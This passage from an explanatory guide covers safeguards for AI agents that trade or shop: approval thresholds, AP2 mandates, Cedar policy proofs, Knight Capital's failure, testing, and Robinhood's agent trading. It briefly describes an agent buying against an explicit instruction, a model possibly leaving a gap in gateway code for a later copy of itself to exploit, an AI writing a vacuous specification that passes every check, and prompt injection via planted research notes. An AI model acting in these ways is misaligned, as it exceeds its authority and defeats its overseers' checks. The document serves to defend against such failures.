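Suppose the owner's assistant also pays bills and sends email, and makes 40 requests a day in total. If each takes 30 seconds to review, the owner spends 20 minutes a day on approvals, or about 120 hours a year. If one request in 500 is bad, a bad one arrives every 12.5 days on average.

That is about 29 bad requests a year. The owner would catch four and approve 25 if they did only as well as Anthropic's testers.

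A threshold could leave only four requests a day for the owner, such as large trades, payments to new recipients and emails to strangers. If bad requests are equally common above and below the threshold, the two arrangements compare like this:

| | Approve everything | Approve only above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the owner reviews | 40 a day | 4 a day |
| Time at 30 seconds each | 20 minutes | 2 minutes |
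| A bad request reaches the owner | Every 12.5 days | Every 125 days |
| A bad request goes through without review | Never | About every 14 days |

The owner could spend two minutes on each of the four requests and still save 12 minutes a day. They would also never review 50 requests in a row.

However, nine out of ten bad requests, about 26 a year, never reach the owner. This is acceptable only if each one can do little harm. With a $50 threshold, those 26 requests could cost at most about $1,300 a year, and with a $500 threshold, about $13,000. An owner should therefore base the threshold on the loss they could tolerate rather than on a convenient number of requests.

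### Approving a purchase before it exists

An owner who wants the assistant to act at 3 a.m. has to approve something in advance. For the share account, the gateway can simply store the owner's conditions, because the owner controls the gateway. Shopping is harder because the merchant and the payment company also need evidence of what the buyer agreed to.

AP2 provides this evidence through mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or do. The signer uses a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the record and that nobody has altered it.

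Each purchase uses two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. Either can be open, meaning it sets conditions for a future purchase, or closed, meaning it authorises one exact purchase. (Older descriptions, such as one from PayPal, use the names "cart mandate" and "intent mandate".)

Suppose the owner wants a particular pair of shoes if the price falls below $100. Based on AP2's *Flow Examples*, the purchase would go like this:

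1. The agent drafts the conditions, including the shoes, the permitted shops and the maximum price.
2. The trusted surface shows these conditions to the owner, who approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint.
3. The trusted surface signs an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate with the owner's key. Both name the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them. The owner can now leave.
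4. The price drops to $95. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs the final checkout.
5. The agent signs two closed mandates with its own key. Each contains a hash of the merchant's checkout, which ties it to this purchase.
6. The credential provider, the company that supplies the payment details, checks the payment mandates against the owner's conditions and issues a payment token.
7. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the merchant, which checks that the cart matches and meets the owner's conditions.
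8. The merchant's payment processor confirms that the payment is for this checkout. The merchant and the processor then return signed receipts.

If the owner is present when the cart is ready, no open mandates are needed. The owner approves the final purchase, and the trusted surface signs the closed mandates with the owner's key.

| Record | Who signs it | Who verifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Open checkout mandate | The owner | The merchant |
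| Open payment mandate | The owner | The credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network |
| Closed checkout mandate | The owner if present, otherwise the agent | The merchant |
| Closed payment mandate | The owner if present, otherwise the agent | The credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network |

In a simpler version, the company that provides the agent signs for the owner, and merchants have to trust that company. AP2's *Agent Authorization* requires the company to make sure the agent can't reach the signing key or use it without the trusted surface.

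The verifiers work like small gateways. They must use deterministic code, even if a merchant also uses a language model to talk to the agent. If a mandate contains a condition that a verifier doesn't recognise, the check fails. The merchant can then ask the owner to come back and approve the final purchase.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists the conditions a mandate can contain, including a price range, a total budget, specific items and a range of dates. It defines the price range in cents, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars, so developers should test the units.

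AP2 also relies on the agent to obey a rule against presenting an open mandate again unless the first attempt fails. The specification treats the agent as a potential attacker, so a careful credential provider shouldn't depend on the agent obeying. The provider can count the uses itself, as someone already has to do for mandates with a total budget.

A signature proves that the owner approved something, but the owner may have missed a mistake. Google Cloud describes a buyer who wants teal shoes but approves blue ones, and concludes that the buyer is responsible. That protects merchants from false complaints, but it is harsh on a buyer who had to judge the colour from a small picture. AP2's specification covers how to verify the evidence in a dispute but leaves the rest of dispute resolution to others.

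### Payment tokens and the card networks

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe took a simpler approach in their Agentic Commerce Protocol, released in September 2025. When a buyer confirms a purchase, the payment company issues a token that works for one merchant, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. The merchant uses the token to take the payment and never receives the card number from the agent.

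A stolen token of this kind is worth little because the thief can't spend it at another shop. The token limits what a merchant can charge, but unlike an AP2 mandate, it isn't a signed record of the items the buyer wanted.

The card networks have their own schemes. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol has agents sign their requests to a merchant's website so the merchant can tell approved agents from unknown programs. The signature identifies the agent but doesn't show what the buyer authorised. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent is closer to AP2 because it records the buyer's instructions.

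These schemes may converge. Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry association that develops login standards and is drawing on both AP2 and Verifiable Intent for new standards. McConvey (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, reports that the three payment companies want their systems to work together. But PYMNTS (2026), in *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards*, doubts that a single protocol will dominate and advises merchants not to wait for one.

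Agents are already making purchases through some of these systems. Birch (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, notes that Visa announced live transactions by agents in July. AP2 seems to be further behind. In late July, Lumar (2026), a company that assesses websites, listed AP2 as in early pilots, with no verified use in a live product outside Google.

### When a valid token allows a forbidden purchase

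*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, August 2026) describes a gap in these arrangements. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The retailer accepts the order because weeks earlier the user approved an access token that lets the agent make purchases, and the token is still valid.

All the records are correct. The retailer recorded an order from the user's account, the payment service recorded the charge, and the agent's provider recorded the instruction not to buy. But the retailer never received that instruction, so it couldn't enforce it.

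Luitel proposes that the agent's provider turn each instruction into a signed record of limits, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase", which the user approves before the agent starts. Every request would include a reference number for the task. If the agent tried to buy something, the retailer would check the signed record and refuse the purchase, even though the access token was valid. Each company would keep a log that shows if anyone has altered it, so that investigators could trace the task from the instruction to the charge.

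AP2 meets some of these requirements, because its open mandates carry the user's limits to the merchant. If the user had never signed a mandate to buy a shirt, a merchant that required one would refuse the order. But an old mandate could still allow the purchase. Suppose the user signed a mandate for a shirt last week, it is valid for a month, and the agent hasn't bought the shirt yet. The agent could use that mandate today, despite the new instruction not to buy. AP2 recommends short expiry times, which would help, but the agent still chooses which mandate to use.

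EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for card payments, has released a draft framework for payments by agents and asked for comments. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that it would give companies involved in a card payment a way to find out what the consumer authorised. That would address the missing information, but a draft doesn't oblige any retailer to check what the consumer authorised.

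US lawmakers and officials have only partly addressed the gap. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records. According to Luitel, the bill wouldn't expressly require evidence connecting different companies' records. NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft paper on agents' identity and permissions in February 2026, but its first project would cover agents inside organisations, not those that shop across the internet.

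The owner of the share account can close the gap without waiting for a standard, because every order goes through one gateway. Each request already includes a task number. When the owner starts a task, they can choose "research only" or "may trade" on the gateway's own screen, and the gateway can store that choice with the number. It then refuses any order from a research-only task, even if the assistant's session token is valid and the order is within every limit. A task the assistant starts by itself should be research only until the owner changes it.

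## Reviewing, testing and changing the trusted code

A research-only task can't trade because a few lines in the gateway refuse its orders. If someone deletes those lines by accident during an update, the owner may not find out until the assistant buys something. Every other limit in the gateway is just as easy to lose, so someone has to check the code before it first runs and whenever it changes.

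### What a review has to establish

For the share account, a reviewer should confirm that:

- every route to the broker passes through the checks
- each rule does what the owner intends
- the gateway refuses an order if something goes wrong
- the assistant can't change the gateway's code, rules or records

Ways around the checks can exist inside the gateway as well as outside it. For example, an old test page might skip the checks and call the function that sends approved orders.

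Even a short rule can be hard to read correctly. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a post from Amazon Web Services, gives an example about a shop's agent. The original rule allowed a discount on orders of 50 or more items unless the order included a limited-edition product. Someone then narrowed the exception to orders of more than 200 items. The added condition makes the rule look stricter but weakens the exception, so an order for 73 limited-edition items would now get the discount.

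AWS wrote that rule in Cedar, its language for rules about who may do what. According to Cedar's documentation, Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error. Ignoring a rule that permits something is safe, because Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, but ignoring a rule that forbids something can let through a request that should be denied. Suppose one rule permits purchases of listed funds and another forbids any purchase that would take the day's turnover above $6,000. If the turnover figure is missing, the second rule causes an error and Cedar allows the purchase. Putting the limit inside the permitting rule solves this, because Cedar then denies the purchase when the figure is missing. Cedar's validator can also warn about rules that rely on a figure that might be missing.

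The assistant may be able to change the gateway without opening its files. If the gateway installs updates from an online code repository that the assistant can write to, the assistant can change the rules. The reviewer also has to protect the data that the rules use, such as the day's total.

### Why the trusted code should be small

Code gets much longer when it has to be fast and helpful to its users. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) compares a plain model of the Cedar language with the program that customers run. The part that evaluates rules and reaches a decision takes 897 lines in the model and 4,877 in the real program, which adds optimisations and better error messages. The code that reads the text of the rules takes another 4,114 lines.

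A gateway for one account needs much less, as long as the owner keeps other features out of it. The news reader, the charts and the assistant's messages may change every few weeks. If they are part of the gateway, each change could break a check, and someone has to review the gateway again. The approval screen does belong in the trusted code because the owner relies on it, so it should be plain and rarely change.

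### How Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its router, a program called SMARS, divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a series of small maintenance mistakes caused the router to fail on August 1, 2012:

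1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left it in the program. Power Peg sent small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was full.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and didn't retest Power Peg, which could no longer tell when to stop.
3. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.
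4. From July 27, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody noticed.
5. From about 8:01 on August 1, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.
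6. When trading began, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the reused setting switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders however many shares Knight had already traded.

While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight's router made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, across 154 stocks and over 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, had sold about $3.15 billion of others it didn't have, and lost more than $460 million.

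Knight's staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix the router by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. The same setting then switched on Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Several controls didn't help. A price limit didn't apply to these orders because they had arrived before the market opened. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't block any orders. Staff could see the position growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Most of the other checks came before the router, and nothing compared the orders leaving it with the orders that had entered. A gateway should therefore run its hard blocks on the final order.

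People wrote this code, and the Market Access Rule had applied to Knight for a year. When Knight reviewed its controls, it mainly listed them and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks had lost nearly $7.5 million after using leftover test data in live trading. Knight fixed that problem without checking whether its other systems could send bad orders.

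The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first case under the rule. Daniel Hawke, an SEC official, said brokers must ask of each component "what would happen if the component malfunctions". The same question is useful for a gateway. If a restart at noon reset the day's total to zero, for instance, the assistant could buy another $5,000 of funds that afternoon.

### Does it still matter whether people wrote the code?

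AI now writes much of the software at leading AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic staff consider Claude's code about as good as human-written code.

The best argument for having a human write the gateway is that its author would be independent of the assistant. If one model writes the gateway and runs the assistant, the same misunderstanding could affect both. A model trying to avoid its limits could also leave a gap in the gateway for a later copy of itself to use. The SEC had a similar concern about customers building their own checks.

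Another argument is that a person can explain why a limit exists and take responsibility for it. But that person doesn't have to write the code, just as the chief executives who certify brokers' controls generally don't write them.

Knight's failure shows that human-written code can be unsafe, and human review has become less reliable as the amount of code has grown. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes review as a bottleneck and says many changes get only a quick skim. After Anthropic introduced AI reviewers, the share of changes that received substantial comments rose from 16% to 54%. AI reviewers also miss bugs. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

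How the code is checked probably matters more than who wrote it, because tests and proofs work the same way for human and AI code. Byron Cook of AWS explains in *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (All Things Distributed, 2026) that ten years of proofs about critical components, including AWS's policy interpreter, let the company use AI coding tools with more confidence.

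The owner of a small gateway can get most of the benefits of both approaches by having an AI write the code, a model from another company look for mistakes, and a person read every line. An owner who can't read code should pay someone who can, or use a gateway that other people have already reviewed.

### What AWS proved about Cedar

Cedar is a good example of a component with machine-checked proofs. For a request q, let P(q) be the set of permitting rules that apply and F(q) the set of forbidding rules that apply. Cedar allows the request exactly when

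P(q) ≠ ∅ and F(q) = ∅

so at least one rule must permit it and none may forbid it.

Disselkoen and colleagues wrote a model of Cedar in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They proved seven properties:

- A forbidding rule always overrides a permitting one.
- Cedar denies a request that no rule permits.
- If Cedar allows a request, some rule permitted it.
- The order of the rules and any duplicates make no difference.
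- Evaluating only the rules relevant to a request, which saves time, gives the same decision as evaluating them all.
- A rule that passes the validator never causes a type error, such as comparing a name with a number.
- Cedar always finishes.

These proofs apply to the Lean model, but customers run a separate program written in Rust. AWS tests whether the two agree by giving both the same random rules and requests. AI Engineer (2026), a conference site, reports that AWS runs about 100 million of these tests a night.

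By 2024, work on the proofs had uncovered four bugs and random testing another 21. Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the tests missed. In one, the Rust program handled a basic operation incorrectly, but no test triggered the problem. In another, badly formed rules crashed the part of the program that reads them, and the tests didn't systematically generate such rules.

### What the proofs leave out

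Two serious flaws in CedarJava, which lets Java programs use Cedar, became public in July 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-55773* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes one that affected services that built rules from text users had typed. An attacker could add "|| true" ("or true") to a permitting rule so that it always applied, or "&& false" ("and false") to a forbidding rule to disable it. OSV's *CVE-2026-55772* (2026) describes a way to make Cedar mistake ordinary data for a reference to something like a user, but only in services that let outsiders choose the names of data fields. Both flaws scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity, and updates have fixed them.

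The proofs were still correct, because they covered Cedar's model and not the Java code around it. A gateway that uses Cedar should keep its rules fixed and never build them from the assistant's text.

The proofs also can't show that the owner wrote the right rules. AWS offers a gateway in which a language model turns plain English into Cedar rules. Other software then checks for rules that allow everything, block everything or contradict one another. It can also report whether a change makes the rules more permissive, which would catch the mistake with the limited-edition discount. But it can't detect that the owner typed $50,000 when they meant $5,000.

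Running totals are harder still, because Cedar evaluates each request separately. In summer 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension that lets rules refer to an agent's earlier actions. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes the mistake of counting only completed transactions, which the SEC also told brokers to avoid. With that mistake, three $2,000 transfers requested at the same time would all pass a $5,000 limit, whereas a rule that adds up the requested amounts would block the third.

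Rules that use Dogwood's history feature can't go through Cedar's automated analysis. A gateway could instead calculate the day's total and give it to Cedar as an ordinary number. Cedar's analysis would still work, but nobody would have proved that the total was right. The share account's limits on daily purchases and turnover would depend on the gateway's unproved code.

The policy engine depends on other trusted code. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) describe a Google DeepMind system that runs an agent's command on a disposable copy of its files and keeps the changes only if a policy allows everything the command did. They proved properties of the policy engine in Lean, but they still have to trust the operating system's kernel, the software that observes the command, the network proxy and the Lean compiler, among other things.

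### When an AI writes the proof

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, proved properties of PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. Their method assumes nothing about the model, which may request any action the framework can represent. They prove a condition of the form

Π(s, a, e, s′)

for every possible action a, where s is the state before the action, e is the effect that leaves the framework and s′ is the state afterwards. In the share account, s could be the dollar total of the day's purchases, ignoring sales for simplicity. The condition could then be that if e is a purchase of x dollars, s + x ≤ 5,000 and s′ = s + x. A smarter model couldn't get around this through the gateway, although it might find another route to the broker.

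Claude models wrote the specification, which states precisely what to prove, and the proof. Dafny, a program that checks proofs, accepted the results. Moon and Varshney had the models write the safety conditions without seeing the code, so that they couldn't just describe what it already did. Moon and Varshney also confirmed that deliberately broken versions of the proof failed.

For comparison, the AI was then shown the code. In one case, it left a field in the specification empty, which made a safety condition true but useless, just as "every recorded order is under $2,000" is true if the gateway never records orders. The flawed specification passed every automatic check.

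A person should therefore read the specification carefully, even if an AI writes everything else. The specification is usually much shorter than the code or the proof. Careful tests are probably enough for the owner of a $50,000 account, but a company that runs gateways for thousands of customers has good reason to pay for proofs as well.

### Turning past failures into tests

Real failures are a good source of tests. With the limits set earlier, the owner could start with these, using a practice account:

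| Past failure | Test | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Knight's router didn't know when orders were full | Fill an order but hide the broker's reply | No second purchase |
| Citigroup's system used −1 for a missing price | Turn off the price feed | The gateway refuses the order |
| A rule counted only completed transfers | Request three $2,000 purchases of different funds at once | The gateway refuses the third |
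| Repeated buying and selling avoided the daily limit | Alternate $2,000 purchases and sales | The gateway refuses the fourth order |
| Temporary limits never returned to normal | Raise a limit for an hour | The old limit returns without anyone's help |

FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a chapter of its 2026 report on brokers, recommends testing whether hard blocks trigger. It also reports that some firms had left certain order types out of their price checks, so the owner should repeat each test for every order type the gateway accepts.

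FINRA criticised some firms for relying on another company's controls without understanding how they worked. An owner who uses a spending cap at the broker should test that too, with an order slightly above the cap. FINRA also criticised firms that couldn't justify their limits or had no record of what their annual review covered. A private investor doesn't have to keep such records, but a note like "$2,000 is 4% of the account" will help when somebody later asks to raise the limit.

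### Releasing a new version

The new version can first run beside the old one. It receives copies of real requests but has no key to the broker, and the owner compares the two versions' decisions. Any difference that the update doesn't explain is probably a bug. The new version can then replace the old one, with a temporary limit of $100 per order for the first week.

Knight also released its code in stages, so a staged release isn't enough on its own. The owner should compare the hash of the program running on each machine with the hash of the version the reviewer approved. This would have immediately shown that Knight's eighth server was running a different version. The owner should also delete unused code, and practise returning to the previous version with trading switched off.

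### Separating the authority to change rules

The assistant can suggest a new limit, but the owner should make the change from a login that the assistant can't use. At a company, someone other than the person who wrote a change should approve it. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes rules stored outside the agent's code, so a security team can change them without editing the agent.

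FINRA found that some firms let staff change limits during the day without approval or a recorded reason. A private investor has nobody else to approve changes, but could make the gateway wait a day before loosening a limit. Tighter limits can take effect immediately.

### Records that show tampering

The gateway should record each request, its decision, the version of the rules and the broker's reply. It can use hashes to make changes visible. If rₙ is the nth record, its hash is

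hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)

where H is the hash function. Each hash depends on the one before it, so changing record 40 changes its hash and every later one. An attacker who controls the whole log could recalculate them all. The gateway should therefore send the latest hash to the owner's phone each day, where neither the assistant nor the gateway can alter it.

Tampering with the log can also weaken the limits. If the gateway calculates the day's total from its log, deleting the records of two purchases lets the assistant spend that money again. Hashes can't reveal a record that was false when it was written, so the owner still needs to check the log against the broker's statement.

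Knight's 97 emails show that recording an error achieves little if nobody reads the record. A gateway that detects a fault in its own records should stop trading until the owner has looked at the fault.

### Stopping orders that have already left

Switching off the assistant doesn't cancel orders that are waiting at the broker. A limit order could fill hours later. A proper stop command should do the following:

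1. Refuse all new orders and discard any that are waiting for approval.
2. Get a list of open orders from the broker and cancel them all, including any missing from the gateway's own records.
3. Check again until the broker shows no open orders, because one sent just before the stop may appear late.
4. End the assistant's session and tell the owner which orders were filled.
5. Stay stopped, even if the computer restarts, until the owner turns trading back on.

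The gateway shouldn't automatically sell what the assistant has bought, because a hurried sale could add to the loss. The owner shouldn't revoke the brokerage key until no open orders remain, since the gateway may need the key to cancel them. If the gateway is faulty, the owner can cancel the orders on the broker's website or by phone.

The owner can practise using the stop command on a small order to buy a fund far below its current price, so that the order is very unlikely to fill. After the command runs, the broker's website should show that the order is cancelled.

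## Judging a live system: AI agents that trade at Robinhood

Robinhood, a US broker with roughly 29 million customers, lets language models request trades, which its own software places. Outsiders can judge much of the design, but not the code, from what Robinhood publishes about the product.

Robinhood opened its platform to AI agents on May 27, 2026 (Robinhood, 2026). Customers who already used an agent, such as Claude Code or ChatGPT, could connect it through MCP and let it trade shares. In late September the company added Robinhood Agents, which run inside its own service and need no technical set-up. Roberts (2026) reports in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that all customers would get access and could choose among models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

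By then, customers had opened more than 150,000 accounts for outside agents, and agents were making nearly 30 million transactions a day. Finder, a financial comparison site, later reported about 200,000 customers and more than $1.6 billion of trading in total. Most of the daily transactions are probably not trades, because even if all $1.6 billion had been traded in one day, the average would be only about $53 per transaction. The count presumably includes price checks and other requests for information.

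Agents could trade only shares at first. By mid-November they could also trade options and cryptocurrency, but they couldn't transfer cryptocurrency out of the account.

### One order, from request to market

Suppose a customer deposits $2,000 and asks an outside agent to buy $1,800 of XMPL. Based on Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* and the June tool list in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, the order would go like this:

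1. Before the first order, the customer gives the AI application the address of Robinhood's MCP server and signs in on a desktop computer. The customer also opens an "Agentic account", a separate account for the agent, and puts the $2,000 in it.
2. The customer asks for the purchase. The model can call get_portfolio to find the available cash, get_equity_quotes for the price, and get_equity_tradability to check that Robinhood allows trades in XMPL.
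3. The model can call review_equity_order, which simulates the order and returns any warnings.
4. The agent may show the customer the details and wait for an answer.
5. The model calls place_equity_order.
6. Robinhood handles the order as a broker and sends it for execution.
7. Robinhood notifies the customer's phone when the agent trades, and the trade appears in the app's activity feed.

The agent can place orders only in the Agentic account, but Robinhood also gives it the customer's other account numbers, balances, positions and order history. Some of this is useful if the customer wants advice on a whole portfolio, but the agent needs none of it to buy $1,800 of XMPL.

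Robinhood's credit card for agents is stricter. The agent gets its own virtual card and, by default, can't see the customer's main card number or any other Robinhood account information. The company could presumably offer a similar restriction for trading.

### Whether the agent has to preview an order

Robinhood has separate tools for simulating an order and placing it, and its tool list doesn't require an agent to simulate an order before placing it. At launch, Robinhood promised that agents would preview orders "when appropriate". The Next Web's *Robinhood is letting AI agents trade stocks and spend money* made the stronger claim that agents must show a preview and wait for approval before certain trades.

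It is safer to assume that the model can skip the simulation. A customer could test this by telling the agent to place a very small order without a review. If Robinhood's server refuses the order and gives the missing review as the reason, the review is compulsory. A refusal from the model would prove little, because the model might behave differently next time.

### Approvals, limits and the stop button

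Robinhood turns trade approvals on by default for its own agents, so the customer reviews each trade before the agent places it. Finder reported in November that Robinhood was still introducing approvals for outside agents and that some customers didn't have them yet. Those customers can tell their agent to ask first, but that safeguard is only an instruction in a prompt.

Customers can also turn approvals off. Under Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, the terms for employees who tested the in-app agent before its release, an automation could run as often as every minute and keep trading until the tester paused or deleted it. That would be up to 390 runs in a trading day of six and a half hours. Few people would carefully review that many requests, so customers who want constant trading have a strong reason to turn approvals off.

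Robinhood calls this feature Loops in the public product. Roberts described it in September as something the new agents could do, but a Robinhood page from the end of October still listed it as "coming soon".

A customer can disconnect an agent with one tap, but under the test terms, disabling the agent didn't cancel orders Robinhood had already received. The public version may differ, but a customer who disconnects an agent should also cancel any open orders.

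The clearest spending limit is the balance of the Agentic account. Roberts reports that customers can also limit how much a Robinhood Agent trades at a time. Robinhood's pages on agentic trading don't give a default for this limit or mention a limit on daily purchases or turnover. The company is more specific about its card, which has a spending limit that only the customer can change.

Coinbase's optional spending caps are more precise, but Robinhood's separate account limits the agent from the start.

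Robinhood's orders must also pass the checks that Rule 15c3-5 requires, but those checks aren't specific to agents or meant to stop bad investments. The protections Robinhood added for agents are the separate account, approvals, simulations, notifications, the disconnect button and a review by support staff when a trade looks wrong.

Robinhood says that in that review, its staff can see exactly what the customer asked the agent to do and compare it with what the agent did. This is plausible for an agent inside Robinhood's app. But a customer's conversation with an outside agent takes place in another company's application, and Robinhood doesn't explain how its staff would see it.

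### How the design measures up

The two versions of the product need separate marks, because Robinhood controls much more of the software around its own agents. These marks reflect what was public by early December 2026:

| Point | Outside agents | Robinhood Agents | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second routes | Partly met | Met | The trading tools reach one account, but an outside agent may have other ways to trade |
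| Request format | Partly met | Partly met | Separate named tools, but no public explanation of how the server handles a repeated order |
| Limits | Partly met | Partly met | A separate balance and, for Robinhood Agents, a reported limit on trade size |
| Isolation | Partly met | Partly met | The order code runs on Robinhood's servers; Robinhood doesn't control where outside agents run or publish how it isolates its own |
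| Credentials | Partly met | Not publicly known | Customers of outside agents sign in through Robinhood, but the connection can read every account |
| Hostile text | Not publicly known | Not publicly known | Robinhood warns about errors but describes no defence against planted instructions |
| Approval | Partly met | Partly met | On by default only for Robinhood Agents; Robinhood doesn't say whether a model writes the text the customer approves |
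| Review of code | Not publicly known | Not publicly known | Robinhood publishes no review of the order tools and says it doesn't audit the agents |

**Second routes.** The "met" rating for Robinhood Agents is based on the July test terms, which limited the agent's trades to agentic accounts. The agent works through tools that Robinhood supplies, so it shouldn't be able to use a browser on the customer's computer. An outside coding agent might be able to, and if that browser is logged in to Robinhood, the agent could trade in the main account. The customer can prevent this by running the outside agent on a computer, or under a user account, that has no Robinhood login.

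**Hostile text.** Robinhood suggests that customers prompt the agent to read news and industry reports and build a portfolio of "little-known tickers across the AI supply chain". This is close to the worst case for a planted research note, because it lets strangers' text influence which small companies the agent picks. If a note reached 2,000 of the 200,000 customers and each one's agent bought $500 of the same share, they would invest $1 million in it.

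Robinhood planned to offer one of OpenAI's cheaper models, GPT-6 Luna, free until the end of the year. That probably encourages many customers to use the same model, so a note that fools one agent may fool many others. Agents can also get data from other companies through Robinhood's "Agent Apps". Under the July terms, Robinhood approved third-party add-ons for the test but didn't independently verify their content.

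A customer who can program could fix several of these weaknesses by putting a private gateway between an outside agent and Robinhood. Robinhood says its server works with other platforms that support MCP, so a small program should be able to connect the same way. The gateway could add the missing limits and hide the customer's other accounts from the agent. But the customer would have to maintain it, which is a lot of work to protect $2,000.

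### The most a $2,000 account can lose

If the customer uses only cash and the agent buys only shares, the largest trading loss is $2,000. A share's price can't fall below zero, and the agent can't move money in from the customer's other accounts. The same limit applies to options and cryptocurrency that the agent buys outright with that cash.

Borrowing removes the limit. The July terms allowed for agentic accounts with margin, which is money borrowed from the broker to trade, and warned that testers could lose more than they had put in. Suppose the broker lends the customer another $2,000 and the agent spends all $4,000 on one share:

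| Fall in the share price | Value of the shares | Left after repaying $2,000 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $3,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 50% | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
| 60% | $1,600 | −$400 | $2,400 |
| 100% | $0 | −$2,000 | $4,000 |

The broker would normally try to sell the shares before the loan exceeded their value, but it might be too late if the price collapsed overnight. A customer who wants the $2,000 limit to hold should therefore avoid margin.

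The $2,000 also doesn't include the cost of running the model. Robinhood planned to charge for most of the models by usage. Its executives told Roberts that the cost of most transactions would be negligible, but an agent that does a lot of research could run up a noticeable bill. Even $20 a month would add up to 12% of the $2,000 deposit in a year.

The disclosure of private information could be much more serious. Suppose the customer has $300,000 in other Robinhood accounts. An outside agent can read those balances and account numbers, and a malicious web page might cause it to send them to a stranger. The stranger might not be able to withdraw anything, but could use the details to impersonate Robinhood in a very convincing message.

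Even without an attack, an outside agent sends the customer data it reads to its AI provider, whose terms govern what happens to that data. In the July test of Robinhood's own agent, a contract barred Anthropic, which supplied the model, from training on testers' data. Customers who bring their own agent have to check their provider's terms. They could also limit what the agent can read by keeping most of their savings with a different broker.

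### Who is responsible for a bad trade?

Robinhood states in its disclosures that customers assume all risk for their agents' orders, and that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents. According to Roberts, the company also argues that hosting agents isn't financial advice, and that relying on an agent is like asking the internet or a friend.

This is a fairly strong argument for outside agents. The customer chooses the model and writes the instructions, and Robinhood receives a request much like one from any other trading program.

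The argument is weaker for Robinhood's own agents. A friend can't usually place an order in someone's brokerage account, and Robinhood chooses which models to offer and builds the tools they use. Suppose a model requests 20 shares and a bug in Robinhood's tool orders 200. The customer didn't choose that tool's code and couldn't have inspected it. Robinhood has a better case if the model misreads an article and requests 200 shares, because its disclaimer covers losses from "agent-generated decisions", which describes the model's mistake better than the tool's.

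Seven House Democrats asked the SEC about these issues on June 23, 2026. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Foster (2026), doesn't name Robinhood, but it quotes disclaimers that closely match the company's. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) connects the lawmakers' questions to Robinhood's new tools.

The letter contains 13 questions. Several directly concern gateway design, such as whether the SEC has required or recommended order-size limits, approval procedures, transaction logs, or restrictions on the customer data models can read. The lawmakers also asked whether the SEC has assessed the risk of prompt injection, whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces the broker's legal duties, and when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or investment adviser.

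They also worried about the wider market. If many agents learn from similar data and react to news in the same way, they could buy or sell together and make prices more volatile. The letter asks whether the SEC has studied this and whether it needs new powers from Congress.

The lawmakers asked for answers by July 31. As of early December, no reply from the SEC appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the agency thinks a broker's disclaimers are enough.

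FINRA has said more, but it hasn't settled the question either. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, by Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, summarises what FINRA's staff learned from brokers about their use of agents. It describes six types of agent, including those that execute trades. The risks it lists include agents acting without human approval, exceeding the authority the user intended, disclosing sensitive data, and making decisions that are hard to trace afterwards.

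The article reminds brokers that existing rules still apply when they use generative AI in their business, and it creates no new ones. This reminder seems to fit an agent that Robinhood offers in its own app better than one a customer connects from outside, but Ruppert doesn't discuss either arrangement.

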